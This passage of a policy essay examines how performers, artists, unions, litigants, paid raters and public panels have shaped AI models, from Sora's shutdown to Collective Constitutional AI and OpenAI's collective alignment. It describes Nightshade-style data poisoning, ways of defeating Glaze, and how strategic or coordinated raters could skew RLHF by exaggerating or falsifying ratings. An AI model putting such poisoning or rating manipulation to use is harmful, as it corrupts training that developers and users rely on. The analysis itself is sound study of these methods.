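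OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing Sora. The app and website shut on April 26, and the company set September 24 as the end date for software developers' access, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the computing power and staff for other work. The app had also lost popularity, falling out of Apple's top 100 in the United States by January after passing a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). The limits on characters may have made Sora less fun, but the novelty could have worn off anyway. The Disney deal ended too, according to Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026).

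Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a film-tools startup, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a summary of a report by The Information. The startup's founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The terms were not settled. The 2025 joint statement contains promises by OpenAI but nothing about a later owner, so performers would probably have to negotiate again.

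### Artists against the image generators

Visual artists had already tried to control the use of their work in AI, with less effect on the models. In November 2022 DeviantArt, a large art-sharing site, launched an image generator called DreamUp and left members' work open to AI training by default. Artists had to opt out one work at a time, or fill in a form for their whole account and wait up to ten days, according to Plagiarism Today's *Lessons from DeviantArt’s AI Debacle* (2022). Members were furious, and by November 12 DeviantArt had reversed the default and labeled every work "noai".

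The protest clearly caused the reversal, since DeviantArt said it was responding to feedback from its community, but it did not change DreamUp's training. DreamUp ran on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had already trained on images from across the web, including some from DeviantArt. The label was a request that other developers not use the art, and *Creatives Fight Back* pointed out that it was unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Some artists called the change "meaningless", according to Dazed.

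According to DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, artists who passed a manual review could ask the company to block their names in DreamUp prompts. This option was less prominent but affected output more directly, because users could no longer request a picture "in the style of" those artists by name, although they could still describe the style.

Stability AI agreed to exclude images registered with Spawning, a startup founded by artists, from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the registry held more than 80 million images, largely through agreements with art platforms. That is equal to about 1.4% of the 5.85 billion images listed in LAION-5B, which Stability AI had used as a source for earlier versions. Anyone who had downloaded those versions could keep using them, and a new model could still learn a similar style from other artists or from unregistered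 copies of the excluded images.

Some artists preferred to protect their pictures themselves. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, alters a picture in ways that people barely notice but that lead a model to learn the wrong style. Its developers reported in 2023 that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions. Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is a form of data poisoning that could, for example, teach a model to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. In experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's output for a single prompt.

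Neither tool offers reliable protection. Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple steps, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with AI, defeated Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 another group released LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them. Artists also can't update a picture that someone has already copied, so protection that works today may fail against later software.

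### Strikes, settlements and lawsuits

Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions won binding rules on AI by striking in 2023. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA for 118, shutting down most scripted American film and television production. Under the writers' contract, studios cannot reduce someone's credit or pay by treating AI-generated text as a writer's work, and cannot require writers to use AI. Under the actors' contract, studios need an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica. For example, a studio that scans an actor for one film must describe any new use of the scan and get her permission.

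These contracts bind studios rather than AI developers. They did not require any company to change a model, and the writers left open whether studios could train AI on their scripts. The contracts ran for only about three years, so the unions have to defend these terms in each new negotiation. SAG-AFTRA has since made some agreements directly with AI companies. One is with Ethovox, a company run by voice actors that is building a voice model. SAG-AFTRA says the agreement guarantees protection and payment for performers who license their voices.

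Authors had no comparable contract with Anthropic, but they could sue. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could legally train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a permanent library of millions of pirated ones. The ruling on pirated books gave the authors leverage because, at the maximum damages of $150,000 per work, Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 works the case eventually covered.

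Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. The authors gave up claims over past conduct but kept the right to sue over future training and text that Claude produces. The settlement made piracy expensive but gave authors no control over training. Anthropic could still buy a printed book, scan it and train on it, which Alsup had ruled was fair use.

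Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model can itself infringe copyright. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled, in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images, that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorized song lyrics. If higher courts take the Munich view, copyright owners could have grounds to demand changes to a model as well as to its filters.

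Music companies have already won such changes in a settlement. In November 2025, Warner Music dropped its lawsuit against Suno, which makes songs from written prompts, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with ones trained on licensed music. This settlement went much further than Anthropic's because it replaced the training data.

By late November 2026, Suno still faced five music copyright cases before one judge in Northern California, three in Massachusetts and one in Illinois, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. On November 24, The Chicks and 15 others joined a class action led by the singer Jason Isbell, which now includes demonstrations of Suno's v6 model. The musicians' claims rely on the right of publicity and an Illinois biometric privacy law rather than copyright. If they win, singers might be able to stop imitations of their voices even when a record company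 owns their recordings.

### Why legal claims could change a model's output

A legal claim largely avoids the free-rider problem. Cranston's own complaint could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity, so he did not need to persuade 200,000 people to cancel subscriptions. Even in a class action, a few named plaintiffs can represent hundreds of thousands of authors who do nothing. Anthropic's settlement was about 31 times what QuitGPT's estimated cancellations would cost OpenAI in a full year.

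SAG-AFTRA and the agencies also gave OpenAI someone to negotiate with. They could say what would satisfy performers and publicly endorse the result, much as the elected negotiators did at Stack Exchange. OpenAI had its own reasons to settle, since it wanted studios to license their characters and had already accepted the principle of consent for living people.

The demand was also easy to carry out. OpenAI could block Cranston's face without retraining Sora, and his representatives could test the block by trying to generate videos of him. But filters are also easy to loosen, and OpenAI later relaxed its rule on photos of private people.

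Legal rights let owners refuse the use of their work or charge for it, but they do not guarantee that a model will behave as the public would like. Disney was willing to license its characters, and the authors who sued Anthropic accepted money without any change to Claude.

### Values that nobody owns

Sora is a rough test of whether the same pressure works for honesty. On October 17, 2025, while OpenAI was tightening its rules on likeness, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora* that NewsGuard had asked the model for videos advancing 20 false claims and got videos for 16. Five of the 20 claims came from Russian disinformation operations. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but even 56% is high for a product whose rules banned misleading videos.

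In November the consumer group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, mainly because of the danger to democracy. The group was speaking for the public and owned nothing that Sora had copied. J.B. Branch, who wrote its letter, said the earlier agreements were "all well and good if you're famous" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*). OpenAI closed the app five months later, for reasons that had little to do with the letter.

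OpenAI may also have found false claims harder to block than faces. A filter can compare a video with pictures of Cranston, but detecting a false claim requires knowledge of the facts and the context. For example, "this medicine is safe" may be true for one patient and dangerously wrong for another. A developer that wants a chatbot to be honest or cautious has to train it to behave well in situations no list of banned outputs could cover.

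The law can still protect these values when a failure injures someone. A person falsely called a criminal by a chatbot may be able to sue for defamation. The lawsuits that probably contributed to GPT-4o's retirement suggest that injured people can press for caution much as performers pressed for consent. But they have to show that the product caused the harm, usually after it is too late to prevent it. Someone who becomes only slightly more misinformed, or slightly less able to trust video, has almost no chance of bringing such a case. State attorneys general can sometimes sue on the public's behalf under consumer-protection laws, but they, rather than users, decide which failures to pursue.

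## Paid raters and public panels asked for their judgments

AI developers pay raters to compare chatbots' answers and judge qualities such as honesty and caution. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each asked about 1,000 members of the public how a chatbot should behave. Unlike protesters, raters and panel members already have the company's attention, but they answer questions the company has written.

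### From a rater's choice to a trained model

When a rater picks the better of two answers, the company decides what "better" means. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described this process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selecting them partly for how closely their judgments matched those of its researchers. It instructed them in writing to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished model. The same contractor could therefore prefer different answers at the two stages even if her own views stayed the same.

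Quality checks limit raters further. A company can include questions whose answers it has already decided, compare raters with one another, and track how long they take. A rater who breaks the instructions on principle looks much like a careless one, and she may lose the work. In 2025 one of Google's raters told The Guardian that new guidelines let the company's model repeat a racial slur if the user had written it first. Raters had to apply the new rule whether or not they agreed with it.

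The company then combines the judgments, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Suppose 70% of raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. The formula then scores the cautious answer about 0.85 higher. Training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, so it may end up giving the cautious answer almost every time rather than 70% of the time. The 30% of raters who preferred the blunt answer narrowed the gap but may have no visible effect on the chatbot.

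Google described its raters' influence as even weaker, telling The Guardian that their ratings were one of many combined measurements and did not directly affect its models. But Google had a reason to play down the work of raters who were complaining. Ratings can also still matter indirectly if managers use them to choose between two versions of a model.

### What raters have demanded

In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had labeled passages about child abuse, torture and suicide for OpenAI, taking home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for toxic text, so the workers helped determine what ChatGPT would not say, though OpenAI had defined the categories.

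That May, more than 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, Facebook or TikTok voted in Nairobi to form a content moderators' union. In July, four former ChatGPT labelers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions and regulate outsourced technology work. The following year, 97 labelers and moderators wrote to President Joe Biden, comparing their conditions to modern slavery. Kenyan data labelers also formed an association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care.

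The ChatGPT labelers could not strike, because Sama had ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Facebook's moderators in Kenya got further by going to court. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya even though Sama had employed them, but it did not decide their case. The workers' main demands were for decent pay, treatment for trauma and secure jobs, not for changes to what a model should say or refuse.

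Google's raters also worked for an outside company. WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products, including its Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries, had lost their jobs the month before. Most worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. Some had been organizing with the Alphabet Workers Union over pay and job security. GlobalLogic paid raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work.

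Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that they had been fired unfairly. The timing fits retaliation, but GlobalLogic told at least one worker that the project was shrinking. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. WIRED also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically, which would weaken the raters' leverage.

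Some raters raised concerns about the quality of the answers. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's answers for another contractor, Appen, warned Congress that the pace of work could make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". GlobalLogic's raters later complained about short deadlines and about judging medical answers without medical training. More time per answer would have improved their jobs and the chatbot's accuracy. But these complaints were about how well they could apply Google's standards, and the raters did not demand a say in setting those standards.

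Outsourcing explains much of paid raters' weakness. The developer can say that it doesn't employ them, and the contractor that does can say that the developer sets the budget. The developer can also move the work to another contractor, whereas the researchers who protested inside OpenAI in 2026 would have been hard to replace.

### Answering strategically

Raters who cannot bargain might still try to influence a model through their answers. Suppose nine people rate the rule "add a warning to every answer about medicine" on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Six are mildly against it, and the three who are mildly in favor decide to exaggerate their ratings.

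| | Six opponents | Three supporters | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | −2 each | 3 each | −0.3 | −2 |
| Supporters exaggerate | −2 each | 10 each | 2 | −2 |

The average changes from "avoid this" to "do this", although nobody's opinion has changed. The median, the middle of the nine ratings, stays at −2 because the supporters were already above it. The opponents could exaggerate in response, and the ratings would then be a poor measure of how strongly anyone felt.

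Raters have less room to exaggerate when they can only pick one of two answers. But Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a rater can still exaggerate across many comparisons. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others gains a large influence over the result by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, such as the length of an answer. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

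Preventing such behavior completely can greatly reduce the benefit to the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. They proved that with k raters, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible group benefit in the worst case. With InstructGPT's 40 contractors, that would be one-fortieth. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

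Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's priorities separately, takes the median for each priority, and makes cautious assumptions where there is little data. Under some further assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each rater judges more examples, and the trained model approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of raters and examples grow. But the median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If the three supporters above had been seriously harmed by bad medical advice, their honest 10s would have counted for no more than a 3.

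These are mathematical results rather than observations of real raters. An organized group would also have to get past the quality checks. Three dissenters out of nine would probably stand out, but if most of a supplier's raters coordinated, their answers would become the consensus that the company used to check everyone else. They would still be secretly giving false answers, so the ethical objections to data poisoning would also apply to them.

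### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited a public panel of 1,002 American adults to give their views. The panel roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on rules collected from the public.

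The participants used Polis, an online tool where they could agree with, disagree with or pass on other people's statements. Once they had voted on enough statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered impossible to carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes. This left 275 statements.

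The researchers wanted rules that people with different outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the probability of agreement in one group multiplied by the probability in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723, while one with 86% support in both would score 0.74 and pass. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

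The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. Participants mostly agreed, and on the median statement the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. This agreement may partly reflect how general the statements were. Few people object to "AI should be respectful", but those who accept it may disagree about what a respectful answer to a question on abortion would be.

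Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. On the usual scale, a 22-point gap means raters would choose the model trained on Anthropic's rules as more harmless about 53% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant. These raters earned at least $15.50 an hour, nearly eight times the highest rate TIME reported for the Kenyan labelers.

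The models also behaved differently in ways that fit their rules. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with public rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. The model with public rules refused political opinion questions more often. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and they did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts between rules.

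The trial had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. In 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long, essay-like constitution, in which that principle is no longer a separate item.

### OpenAI's panel and its specification

OpenAI tested its existing rules against public opinion instead of asking for new ones. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their views in their own languages. Each person reviewed five to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

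OpenAI compared these rankings with the model specification by having a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the written rules. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the rules, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. The main disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience.

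Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rule on political content but declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support for it. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, saying it needed more research and product work.

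The clarification changed very little. OpenAI's February 2025 specification already allowed general persuasive political content, including content for or against a particular politician. The October version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any political topic. Both versions use a campaign speech as an example of what the model should write. The October version also adds an example of the model criticizing "conversion therapy", a discredited attempt to change people's sexuality or gender identity. The panel may well have prompted this addition, since criticism of pseudoscience was one of the main disagreements, but the specification does not say where the example came from.

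The ban on erotica remained. OpenAI had acknowledged by February that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", so on this point the panel confirmed a demand the company already knew about.

A clearer rule changes behavior only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, and less often with some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

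OpenAI returned to the panel's responses in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 of the prompts. Participants had written some of the criteria and rated criteria from −10 to 10. They wanted an answer about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. Some criteria contradicted each other. One participant wanted an answer about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal to leave out religious commentary, while another wanted it to include the Islamic context.

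The researchers checked the criteria with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. People preferred the answer that the criteria scored higher a little over 60% of the time. A shorter version of the dataset keeps only two to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views on the panel. Both versions rely on average ratings, so participants could have gained influence by exaggerating their ratings, although there is no sign that they did.

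Outsiders can use CoVal to measure the gap between a model's answers and what these participants wanted, but it did not commit OpenAI to closing that gap. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment, but its own staff continued to approve every change to the specification.

### Advice and accountability

Panel members can influence a model's written values with little effort. Anthropic's participants contributed to a principle in Claude's constitution by filling in an online survey, whereas QuitGPT's 4.5 million supporters helped win, at most, some wording in one customer's contract. Panel members can also be more representative than protesters. The Keep4o campaigners could not show that most ChatGPT users agreed with them, but a well-chosen sample can show roughly what a population thinks.

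But both companies decided who would take part, what participants would discuss and which results to use. Hitzig and colleagues list the 12 parts of the specification behind OpenAI's prompts, which cover topics such as fairness, empathy and erotica. Participants could not vote on military contracts or on how long to keep an old model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process did not cover a company's organization or governance either.

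Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Someone ranking four answers sees one conversation, while the company has to consider what would happen if millions of people could make the same request. For example, under OpenAI's specification, if a 41-year-old father asks the model to challenge his choice of candidate, it should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him. If the model did tailor them, a campaign could pose as the voter it wanted to manipulate and collect the arguments most likely to work on him.

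OpenAI also has legal duties that it cannot hand over to the 1,000 people who took its survey. If a chatbot gives sexual material to a child or encourages a suicide, the victim's family will sue the developer. OpenAI said it had weighed participants' preferences against its safety policy, practical constraints and risks that its data could not reveal.

Critics can still object that nobody outside OpenAI can hold it to account. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism when citizens have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. OpenAI's participants had no such assurance, and they could not appeal when the company declined a change. Expertise is also a better reason to overrule the public on biological weapons than on whether a chatbot should be blunt or write erotica for adults, where much of the disagreement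 is about values. OpenAI conceded that a process with so many automated steps might not have enough legitimacy.

The results mostly support the critics about power. The political change was a clarification, which OpenAI defines as a change that already fits the specification's principles. The company declined or postponed the two larger changes that participants wanted. It also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with greater authority, which users cannot override. Panels seem to have the most influence where a developer has no firm view or has overlooked something, as Anthropic apparently had with disability.

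A developer could give a panel more power without letting it write every rule. The developer could let an independent body choose the questions and the sample, and promise in advance to adopt each proposal that passed a threshold or publish, within 30 days, its reasons for refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish data from their panels, which lets outsiders check some of their conclusions. Participants would still need a way to enforce the promise, such as a contract, a regulator or enough customers willing to leave if the company broke it.
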